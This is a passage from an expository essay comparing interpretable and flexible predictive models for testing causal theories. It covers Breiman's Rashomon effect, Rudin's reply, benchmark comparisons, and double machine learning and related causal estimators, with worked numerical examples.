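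Beisbart and Räz also discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, limits how much scientists can learn from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the thing it represents. A network that identifies skin cancer can improve scientists' understanding of the disease if other evidence supports a connection between the disease and the patterns the network uses. This fits the flu example, where anyone could read the +12 but only knowledge about who gets vaccinated would show that it was not an effect.

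The disagreement among computer scientists is more about explanations of the model itself. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One believes that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, and the other that they can explain black boxes after training. The first camp includes Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. Both camps must ensure that an explanation is faithful, meaning true to the model's behaviour, because a false but convincing one creates unjustified confidence.

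Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears, but they can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts a study in which many of these methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They looked right because people also find edges striking. Leavitt and Morcos therefore want researchers to state hypotheses about a network that an experiment could refute.

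*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this demand, arguing that an interpretation should be falsifiable, be reproducible across runs and kinds of data, and predict how the model will behave in new situations. Its example is a unit in a translation network that makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the unit might represent either "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. The paper rates four families of methods against these standards, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none currently meets all three.

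Regression coefficients do not automatically meet them either. A hypothesis about the sign of a coefficient is falsifiable, and anyone who fits the same equation to the same data will get the same number. But the teams that studied red cards chose different controls and so reached different results. Predicting correctly is even harder. Anyone who interpreted the +12 as an effect would expect a fully vaccinated population to have more flu than an unvaccinated one, when its risk would be 3 points lower.

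## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Researchers who choose an interpretable model usually expect to lose some accuracy because they think it is less flexible, meaning that it can represent a narrower range of relationships. A linear regression can represent only straight lines. An additive model gives each variable its own curve, and a random forest can also capture almost any interaction between variables. If the real relationships are complicated, a more flexible model should approximate them better, but it will also be harder to interpret.

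### Two cultures and a dilemma

The best-known statement of this trade-off is in the 2001 article in which Breiman criticised the salary regression. The article describes two cultures of data analysis. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimate its parameters and check the fit. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outcome, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and 2% were algorithmic modellers. Bradley Efron replied in a comment printed with the article that the second group was a lot bigger than that, at least around Stanford.

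Breiman's sympathies came from years of consulting. In one project, large linear regressions on more than 450 weather variables gave too many false alarms when predicting Los Angeles smog 12 hours ahead. In another, a decision tree identified with 95% accuracy whether a chemical compound contained chlorine.

The "Occam dilemma" is Breiman's name for the conflict between simplicity and accuracy, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The evidence was a comparison of error rates on new cases, of which these are examples:

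| Task | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Identifying types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diagnosing diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |

The forest was more accurate than the tree every time, but the margin varied widely. On letters, where the image almost completely determines which letter it is, the forest made about a quarter as many errors. On diabetes, where patients with the same measurements can have different diagnoses, it was about one percentage point more accurate. Breiman also compared forests with 18 other methods, some linear, and the forest was the most accurate on all four data sets in that comparison. Its error rate was below 9% on each, so these problems also had little noise.

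### Many models with the same accuracy

Breiman's second theme, the Rashomon effect, takes its name from a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 candidates, and many may fit almost equally well. Breiman illustrates this with three equations whose errors are within 1% of each other:

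$$y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$$

$$y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$$

$$y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$$

Only $x_8$ appears twice, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. A researcher who theorizes that $x_{12}$ drives the outcome would find support in the first equation, but $x_{12}$ does not appear in the other two. Flexible learners have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new cases.

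A good fit therefore does not show which causal story is true. Rival stories sometimes fit equally well. If trust in a shop and the intention to buy there have a correlation of 0.5, a regression of intention on trust explains 25% of the variance, and so does a regression of trust on intention. Collecting more data on these two variables would not make one regression explain more than the other.

In another comment printed with Breiman's article, the statistician D. R. Cox preferred to start from a scientific question and wanted analysts to avoid automatic variable selection. His approach solves part of the problem. Someone who writes down one equation before seeing the data has not searched through 140,000 of them, so the test of its coefficients is fair. But a colleague with a rival theory can write down a different equation that fits just as well. Deciding between them requires something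 besides fit, such as an experiment for which the two theories predict different results.

### When the wrong model predicts better

Accuracy can even favour a model that is known to be wrong. Shmueli explains this with a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

$$E\big(Y - \hat f(x)\big)^2 = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The first term, $\sigma^2$, is noise that no model can predict. Bias is the error that remains, however large the sample, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to avoid bias, whereas one who wants to predict cares only about the total error.

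Take a variable that really does affect the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.1. The noise has variance 1, the variable also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other variables, and there are 50 people in the sample. Leaving the variable out adds a squared bias of

$$0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.01$$

Keeping it means estimating one more coefficient, which adds a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{1}{50} = 0.02$$

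The model without the real cause therefore predicts slightly better. The two errors are equal with 100 people, and with 1,000 the true model predicts better because the variance has fallen to 0.001. An analyst with $n = 50$ could drop the variable to improve prediction, but would be wrong to conclude that it has no effect.

The conflict is worse when this variable is correlated with a treatment in the model. If the correlation is 0.9, the treatment captures most of what the variable adds to the predictions, so the squared bias from dropping the variable is only 0.01 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0019. Dropping it improves predictions on average until the sample exceeds about 526 people. But the variable may be a confounder, and by the omitted-variable formula, dropping it shifts the treatment's coefficient by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

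The formula also weakens the Occam dilemma. Flexible learners tend to have low bias and high variance, so when data are scarce or noisy, a model that is too simple to be true may predict better than a flexible one.

### Rudin's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) goes further in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She argues that Breiman's two themes undermine each other, because if many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

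The argument is that noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, it contains a complicated function and all the functions close to it, and these usually include a smoother one. This requires that simple functions can approximate complicated ones well and that the problem is noisy. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not a noisy problem, because the same image always shows a chair. Rudin agrees that neural networks dominate there, but they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

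The reply depends on what counts as simple. Rudin thinks that Breiman meant only linear models and trees grown with CART, an algorithm he helped invent in 1984. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card, such as an additive model with few variables. The difference can be large, as with the risk that an offender commits another crime. That risk falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that an additive model can represent but a straight line can't.

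Rudin's list of simple models also includes small trees that a computer has optimised as a whole. CART chooses one split at a time, which can go wrong. Imagine that outgoing people do well in sales and quiet people do well in accounting, with equal numbers in all four combinations of personality and job. Splitting by personality alone does not improve the predictions, and neither does splitting by job, so CART has no reason to begin with either. An algorithm that compares whole trees finds that the two splits together predict perfectly. (An additive model would fail here, so which kind of simple model works depends on the problem.)

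Rudin found that complex methods predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York no better than logistic regression did. The records included electrical data going back to the 1880s, and engineers who could understand the regression helped find faults in the data.

Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, described an older case in another comment on Breiman's article. He built a scorecard, an additive model that divides each characteristic of a customer into ranges and assigns points to each range. Every version with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on new customers. Hoadley kept the one with 27 and called it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data, and adding interactions did not improve it. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but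 Rudin considers it the norm and cites later experiments on credit data with similar results.

Hoadley warned that this might not work on every data set, and he gave no error rates in his comment. Only one of the Fat Scorecard's 162 point values was statistically significant at the 5% level, so he had to ignore the textbook rules on significance to get a good model. Although a loan officer could read every number on the scorecard, a researcher could have used almost none of them to support a hypothesis about why people fail to repay.

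Rudin's argument is therefore more useful to people who need a readable model for making decisions than to people who test theories. If many simple models are equally accurate, choosing one because it is simple gives no assurance that it describes the real causes. Rudin accepts this and recommends separate methods for causal questions, such as matching people who are nearly identical except for the treatment.

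### Predicting the lives of families

The Fragile Families Challenge, which ran from March to August 2017, tested simple and complex models on a typical problem in the social sciences. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

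The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. For grades and material hardship, the best entries had an $R^2$ of about 0.2 on families the teams had not seen, so their squared error was about 20% lower than if they had predicted the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the best $R^2$ was about 0.05. The organisers also fitted a regression with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or a close substitute for it, measured when the child was nine. This regression predicted only slightly less accurately than the best entries and more accurately than many of the others.

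The entries also resembled each other. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Rudin's account would lead us to expect this of a noisy problem, if "noise" includes every unmeasured cause.

The small sample probably contributed too. *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences* (Allen and Tkatchenko, 2022) lists conditions under which flexible models gain little, and most of them are common in survey research. If four variables each have ten equally common values, each combination of the four describes only 0.01% of people, so an analyst needs tens of thousands of cases to learn how the variables interact. Recording a continuous quantity such as weight in a few broad ranges can hide a curve. A yes-or-no variable can't have a curved effect, so a flexible learner can improve on a linear model of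 such variables only by finding interactions. In the paper's simulations, the advantage of a flexible method shrank as the sample got smaller or more values were removed. A flexible learner could gain little from 213 students' trust ratings on a seven-point scale.

### Predicting how cells respond

A more recent dispute concerns biology, where data are plentiful. Researchers can raise or lower the activity of one gene in a cell (a perturbation) and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several groups have built foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting these responses without an experiment.

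*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple rules. In the first test, the task was to predict the effect of perturbing two genes at once. The simple rule added the effects of perturbing each gene alone. If one perturbation raises a gene's activity by 1 on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.5, the predicted increase for both together is 1.5. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule.

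The winning rule was nonetheless wrong about something biologists want to know. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 genetic interactions in the data, which are cases where the joint effect differed clearly from the sum. They made up about 4% of the 124,000 possible cases. The additive rule misses every one of them by construction and still had the lowest average error. It is a real example of Shmueli's point that a wrong model can predict better. (The networks did not detect the interactions well either.)

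A second test used single-gene perturbations that were not in the models' training data. No network consistently predicted their effects better than a linear model, or even better than the average response to other perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model that used data from perturbation experiments on another type of cell. Although linear, this model was hard to interpret because it described each perturbation by ten computed numbers that have no names.

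The study used only four data sets, all from cancer cells, and other researchers soon challenged its conclusion. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, from October 2025, attributes that conclusion to the way researchers had measured errors. Many genes hardly respond to a given perturbation, so a measure that counts all genes equally can give a good score to a model that predicts the average. Across 14 data sets, deep networks beat the average and the linear model on measures that distinguished good predictions from bad ones more reliably. In some cases, they also beat the additive rule.

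*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. In nine data sets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the prediction problems but did poorly on about 30%. Networks did better on that 30%, predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, though not how strongly. Averaging over all the problems hid this advantage. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) adds that models built on foundation models predict well mainly when a response resembles one in their training data, so their score depends heavily on which perturbations the test includes.

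The question isn't settled, and a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the predictions of a linear model that used a language model's descriptions of genes had a correlation of 0.515 with the observed changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network.

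### Tables of data

Most theory testing uses ordinary tables, with a row for each person and a column for each variable. For decades boosted trees were the most accurate general method for such data, ahead of neural networks, but that has changed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) traces the change to a series of networks called TabPFN, whose second version was the first of its kind to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. The company trains these networks on artificial tables generated from random systems of structural equations. When a user supplies a real table, the network uses all the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing outcomes, without further training. For yes-or-no outcomes, its last step resembles the nearest-neighbour method, because it averages the known outcomes and gives more weight to similar rows.

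According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest version, released in September 2026, ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, and wins 96% of its comparisons with the best method that is not a foundation model. It also ranks first overall on another benchmark, which includes predictions for later years or for groups absent from training. Other neural networks, which analysts had tuned and combined, are still ahead on such predictions and on the largest tables.

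Rudin's remark that neural networks have made no dent on noisy problems is therefore out of date about which method ranks first. Her main claim is about how much accuracy a simple model loses. A win rate doesn't measure that, because a method that was better by 0.001 every time would win 100% of its comparisons.

Clinical data give a better idea of the margins. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on medical data sets. A score of 1 is perfect:

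| Data set | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Seriously ill patients (SUPPORT2) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

No gap is larger than 0.033, and the boosted trees do better on both intensive-care data sets. The small gaps fit Rudin's view that good methods perform similarly on noisy problems. But both methods are flexible, so the table does not show how an additive model would have performed.

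TabArena includes simpler models. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, which is essentially an additive model built from small trees. Neither is among the ten most accurate methods, since Prior Labs reports that those are now all foundation models or automated systems that combine many models. The most accurate methods on a broad collection of tables are therefore not readable ones. The ranking doesn't measure how much accuracy the readable models lose, and the loss probably varies greatly between data sets. A researcher can measure it for a particular study by fitting an additive model, running a network like TabPFN on the same table, and comparing their errors on people whose data neither model was given.

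## How can flexible learners estimate a causal effect chosen in advance?

A researcher can get both a network's accuracy and a readable result by using the network for only part of the analysis. Suppose an employment office wants to know how a training course affects wages, and the applicants who chose the course differ from the others in age and schooling. The analyst has to adjust for age and schooling but has no hypothesis about how wages depend on them. Statisticians call such a relationship a nuisance function because the analyst needs it only to estimate the effect of interest. A forest or a network can learn the nuisance functions, since only the estimated effect needs to be readable.

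Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed the best-known method of this kind, double machine learning. It usually starts from the partially linear model:

$$Y = \theta T + g(X) + U, \qquad T = m(X) + V$$

Here $X$ stands for the controls. The functions $g$ and $m$ can have any shape, so only the term $\theta T$ has to be linear. $U$ and $V$ are what remains of the outcome and the treatment, and both average zero at every value of the controls. If the controls account for all confounding, $\theta$ is the effect of one more unit of treatment.

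### Residuals on residuals

The obvious procedure can give badly biased estimates of the effect of training. In this procedure, we learn $g$, subtract its predictions from wages and regress the rest on training. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the bias when they used a random forest on simulated data, even though $g$ was a smooth function of a few variables, which should have suited a forest.

The bias arises because flexible learners smooth. A forest averages the most educated applicants with slightly less educated ones, so it predicts wages for them that are a little too low. If educated people also take the course more often, the regression credits the missing wages to training. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this procedure adjusts only the outcome and still uses all the variation in the treatment, including the part that depends on the controls.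 Double machine learning removes that part as well:

1. Divide the sample at random into, say, five parts, and set one aside.
2. Using the other four, train one learner to predict the outcome from the controls and another to predict the treatment from the controls.
3. Apply both learners to the people in the part set aside, and keep the two residuals for each person.
4. Repeat this for the other parts, so that everyone has residuals from learners that were not trained on their data.
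5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of $\theta$.

With linear regressions as the learners and no division of the sample, this would give the ordinary regression coefficient, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

For a small example, suppose the course varies in length. Four applicants attended for one week more, one week less, two weeks more and two weeks less than their controls predicted:

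| Treatment residual (weeks) | Outcome residual (dollars an hour) | Product | Treatment residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| −2 | −4.2 | 8.4 | 4 |
| Sum | | 20 | 10 |

The estimated effect is 20/10 = 2 dollars an hour for each week of training. For the standard error, the analyst works out how far each outcome residual is from twice the treatment residual, which gives $\hat e$ = 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, and then computes

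$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum \hat V_i^2\, \hat e_i^2}}{\sum \hat V_i^2} = \frac{\sqrt{0.34}}{10} \approx 0.06$$

where $\hat V_i$ is person $i$'s treatment residual. (Four people are far too few for this formula, which relies on a large sample.)

Dividing the sample in this way is called cross-fitting, and it guards against overfitting. If an analyst used the nearest-neighbour method with one neighbour and did not divide the sample, each person's nearest neighbour would be themselves, every residual would be zero, and the estimate would be 0/0. Milder overfitting gives a biased estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that dividing the sample into four or five parts usually worked better than dividing it into two. Because the result depends somewhat on the random division, they repeat the procedure, 100 times in their applications, and report the median. Software such as the R package *crossfit*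 (2026) automates the division and lets the user supply the learners.

### Why the two errors multiply

Suppose that for some person the prediction of the treatment is too high by $a$ and the prediction of the outcome is too high by $b$. The residuals are then $V - a$ and $\theta V + U - b$. When the analyst multiplies and averages them over many people, the terms that contain an error and a single $V$ or $U$ average out, because the learners were not trained on these people. In a large sample this leaves

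$$\hat\theta \approx \frac{\theta\,\sigma_V^2 + \text{average of } ab}{\sigma_V^2 + \text{average of } a^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of $V$. If $\theta$ is 2, $\sigma_V^2$ is 1 and every prediction is off by 0.1, the estimate is 1.99 when the two errors always have the same sign and 1.97 when they always have opposite signs. Errors of 0.1 thus shift the estimate by no more than 0.03.

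The formula for residual-on-residual regression includes $a^2$ as well as the product $ab$, so the errors do not matter only as a product, as is often said. They do in a variant described by Chernozhukov and colleagues, where the analyst estimates $g$ itself instead of predicting the outcome from the controls alone. The difference disappears when the true effect is zero, because only the average of $ab$ then remains in the numerator. Testing for a zero effect in this way is essentially the same as using the generalised covariance measure.

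It is enough for both typical errors to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for a sample of 10,000. The standard error of $\theta$ falls like $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 for the same sample. The learners can therefore be much less precise than the estimate of $\theta$, but with many controls, even this modest accuracy requires the nuisance functions to have some structure.

### Effects that differ between people

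The partially linear model assumes the same effect for everyone. If effects differ, $\theta$ is a weighted average of them, with the same weights as in a linear regression. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that $\theta$ still has a weakly causal interpretation. But in the example of two towns, where the course raised test scores by 0 points in one and 10 in the other, even perfect learners would give 2.65 instead of the average effect of 5.

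Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which a learner predicts each person's outcome with the treatment, $\hat g(1,X)$, and without it, $\hat g(0,X)$. The analyst computes a score for each person and averages the scores:

$$s = \hat g(1,X) - \hat g(0,X) + \frac{T\,(Y - \hat g(1,X))}{\hat m(X)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - \hat g(0,X))}{1-\hat m(X)}$$

The last two terms correct the predictions. Suppose that in the second town, where 10% of applicants take the course, trained people score 60 on average and untrained people 50, but the learner predicts only 54 for trained people. The predictions alone give an effect of 4. The trained tenth, however, score 6 points above their predictions on average, and dividing by 0.1 multiplies this by ten. Averaged over the whole town, the correction is 6 points, so the estimate is 10, the true effect. Errors in the share of people trained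 have these consequences:

| Predicted score if trained | Predicted share trained | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 0.2 (wrong) | 10 |
| 54 (wrong) | 0.1 (correct) | 10 |
| 54 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 7 |

Statisticians call this property double robustness because the estimate is wrong only if both predictions are wrong. The estimate can still depend heavily on a few people when hardly anyone of a certain kind receives the treatment. If the predicted share is 0.01, one trained person's deviation is multiplied by 100.

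Targeted learning, developed by Mark van der Laan and colleagues, uses the same ingredients but corrects the predictions before averaging them. In the second town, it would raise the prediction for trained people from 54 to 60, where the weighted errors average zero, and then take the average difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, correcting the predictions first keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, whereas adding a correction after averaging can produce an impossible result.

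### Savings plans and simulated studies

Chernozhukov and colleagues used their method to study whether access to a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that some American employers offer, makes people save more. Employers do not offer plans at random, but earlier researchers had argued that when the plans were new, people chose jobs for the income rather than the plan. If so, eligibility is as good as random among people with the same income and a few other characteristics.

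In survey data from 1991, eligible people had 19,559 dollars more in net financial assets than others. After adjusting for nine characteristics, the partially linear model gave effects between 7,717 and 9,247 dollars, depending on the learner, and the version that allowed unequal effects gave 6,830 to 8,105. The learners included the lasso, forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. Most standard errors were between 1,200 and 1,500 dollars, so the choice of learner hardly mattered.

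The older studies had used a simple equation with a few terms and found broadly similar effects. Nearly all of the change from the plain difference therefore came from adjusting for income and the other characteristics, and very little came from making the adjustment flexible. The benefit of machine learning here was mainly reassurance that the simple equation was adequate, which nobody could be sure of before the reanalysis.

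Showing how often flexibility matters takes more than one data set. *All models are wrong, but which are useful?* (Rudolph, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on thousands of randomly generated populations, partly because researchers who run simulations tend to choose a few settings that suit their own method. Each population had a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and six confounders, five of them yes-or-no. The study varied how strongly the confounders interacted and how curved their effects were. It tested two parametric methods, one based on a logistic regression for the outcome and one on a parametric model of who receives treatment, against targeted learning and Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees.

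The two flexible methods could reduce bias substantially in large samples with interactions and curved relationships, and they performed almost as well as the parametric methods in small samples with simple relationships. This weakens the argument that flexible methods work only with enormous samples. But there were only six confounders, all available to the analyst, and the researchers excluded populations in which some kinds of people almost never received one of the treatments. Real studies often have more confounders, some of them unmeasured, and involve populations like those excluded here.

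### Testing a theory about who is affected

Suppose the theory is that the course helps inexperienced applicants most. The usual test is a coefficient for training × experience. With the scores $s$, the researcher can instead subtract the average score for inexperienced applicants from the average for experienced ones and compute a standard error for the difference. The hypothesis still concerns one number, and the researcher still names the moderator in advance, but the adjustment for confounders no longer has to be linear.

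Causal forests also search for the moderators. Stefan Wager and Susan Athey designed them to estimate how an effect varies with people's characteristics. A causal tree chooses splits that separate large effects from small ones, whereas an ordinary tree separates high outcomes from low ones. In the standard version, each tree uses half of its data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so chance patterns that influenced the splits do not also inflate the estimates.

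Daoud calls this approach inductive, in contrast to naming the moderator in advance. A forest could find that the benefit of college depends on a combination of race, gender, class and region, but it searches through many possible combinations. Ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 375 two-, three- and four-way interactions. If none were real, testing each at the 5% level would still give about 19 significant results on average.

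Daoud suggests combining the two approaches. The researcher lets a forest search one sample, interprets what it finds to help develop the theory, and tests the resulting hypothesis on new data with an ordinary interaction term. Even if the new data confirm the pattern, the moderator may not be a cause. If college benefits one racial group less than others, the reason may be discrimination or weaker professional networks. The effects are also averages for people with the same recorded characteristics, not effects for individuals, because nobody observes the same person both with and without college.

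Farrell and colleagues keep more of the theory in the model. In their network for loan demand, which outputs an intercept $\theta_1$ and a slope $\theta_2$ for each kind of customer, the probability that a customer with characteristics $x$ applies at interest rate $r$ is

$$P(\text{apply}) = G\big(\theta_1(x) + \theta_2(x)\,r\big)$$

where $G$ is the logistic function. The network does not have to learn how demand responds to price, since the equation fixes the form of that response. The authors use double machine learning to put confidence intervals around summaries such as expected profit. A theory that poorer customers are more sensitive to price would imply that $\theta_2(x)$ is on average more negative for them. The test assumes that the logistic form is right, so a wrong form could create differences between customers that do not exist.

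Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly combine a readable equation with an unrestricted function of other variables. They aim to predict outcomes such as how long surgery patients stay in intensive care, and their coefficients also depend on the readable equation having the right form.

### Matching

Rudin prefers matching people to fitting an equation. In the methods she calls Almost Matching Exactly, the analyst compares the outcomes of people who are nearly identical except for the treatment. Readers can inspect the matched groups and object that, say, two applicants worked in different industries, a criticism they could not make from a coefficient alone.

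Such people are hard to find. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible profiles, so a sample of 1,000 has on average less than one person for each. The methods therefore have to ignore unimportant differences, which they typically identify by learning which characteristics predict the outcome. Rudin calls the approach model-free because no single model produces the causal conclusion, but it still depends on prediction to define who is similar.

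### LaLonde's challenge

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether observational methods could recover the result of a randomised experiment, the National Supported Work programme that Słoczyński later reanalysed. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and used the regression methods of the time. Many of the estimates were far from the experimental result, and often large and negative.

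Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with ten estimators on a widely used subset of the data, with 185 male participants. These men had earned about 1,500 dollars in 1975, before the programme, while men in the two surveys had earned about 14,000 and 19,000. Imbens and Xu also trimmed the samples, which means dropping people who have no close counterpart in the other group. The effects on yearly earnings, in dollars, were:

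| | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | 1,794 | 1,794 |
| Plain difference from the survey | −8,497 | −15,204 |
| Adjusted estimates | all positive, several near 1,794 | 4 to 2,420 |
| Experimental result, trimmed sample | 1,911 | 306 |
| Adjusted estimates, trimmed sample | around 1,911 | all negative |

A doubly robust method with random forests came close to the experimental estimate of 1,794 with both surveys. This does not clearly show an advantage for machine learning, because other methods, including matching, also did well with the first survey, and the estimates from that survey were statistically indistinguishable from one another. After trimming, the choice of method mattered less. The negative estimates in the last column have large standard errors, so they do not clearly contradict the experiment.

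Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using earnings in 1975 as the outcome. The programme had not yet started, so the true effect was zero. Every method produced a large negative estimate when it used the surveys. Perhaps the participants differed from similar-looking survey respondents in ways nobody recorded. Or earnings in 1975 may themselves be an important confounder, which the test has to leave out of the controls. Either way, the test does not support the assumption that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding, and the good results with the first survey may be partly luck. Most of the modern estimates were also negative with LaLonde's original sample of men, for whom earnings in 1974 are missing.

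The results were worse for theories about who benefits. With the experimental data, a causal forest estimated effects between −236 and 3,817 dollars for different kinds of participants. With the first survey as the comparison group, the estimates ranged from −5,667 to 7,102 dollars, and more than a quarter were negative. A researcher without the experiment could have found the right average effect and still concluded that the programme harmed many participants. Trimming brought the two sets of estimates closer together, but the survey estimates still had a much wider range than the experimental ones.

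### Causal foundation models

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes the newest methods, which use neural networks that learn to estimate causal effects in general and can then handle a new table without further training. Like TabPFN, these networks train on artificial tables from random systems of structural equations. Unlike TabPFN's, their training program also computes what would happen if someone set the treatment to a chosen value, and the network must predict this result from the observational table alone.

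Stith and colleagues report that these networks match or beat leading estimators, including double machine learning, even when analysts tune the older methods separately for each data set. They compared the methods on versions of LaLonde's data with simulated outcomes. Those outcomes depend only on the recorded characteristics, so the benchmark has no unmeasured confounding, and the networks have not passed LaLonde's test.

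A network of this kind learns its causal assumptions from the systems in its training data. The training systems for *Do-PFN* (2025) include some with hidden confounders, so its estimates can reflect greater uncertainty when the data fit several effects. Another network, CausalPFN, was trained only on systems without hidden confounders, and is more accurate when there are none. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) offers separate networks for different situations, for example when the researcher has an instrumental variable. The user still has to know which situation applies, and the assumptions are harder to see than in an equation.

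The intervals around an average effect are also a concern for theory testing. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (2026) warns that these intervals can fail when a researcher combines a network's results for individuals. The networks in Stith and colleagues' comparison could have this problem because they predict each person's effect separately, without reporting how the errors for different people are related. If the effects for 1,000 people each have an uncertainty of 1, their average has an uncertainty of about 0.03 when the errors are independent, but 1 when the network makes the same mistake for everyone.

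### What the analyst still has to decide

None of these methods can adjust for something that nobody measured. If motivated applicants volunteer for the course, and the recorded controls are unrelated to motivation, the treatment residuals still contain motivation, and double machine learning gives the same inflated estimate as a regression. A placebo test can sometimes reveal such a problem, and good data can make it less likely. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before the prize, and the study passed its placebo tests easily.

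Flexible learners also don't identify which variables are suitable controls. If the analyst includes a mediator such as skill, a forest will use it, and the estimate will cover only the direct effect, as in a regression. Flexible learners make this mistake more tempting because they can handle hundreds of variables without the analyst having to think about each one.

A single effect may also provide little evidence about a theory's mechanism. A researcher would expect an effect of 3.50 dollars if the course taught useful skills, but also if it taught nothing and employers liked the certificate. To tell these theories apart, the researcher needs separate estimands for the direct and indirect effects, along with the extra assumptions that mediation requires. Testing Gefen and colleagues' theory of online shopping this way could take up to twelve estimands.

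## What can predictive accuracy reveal about a causal theory?

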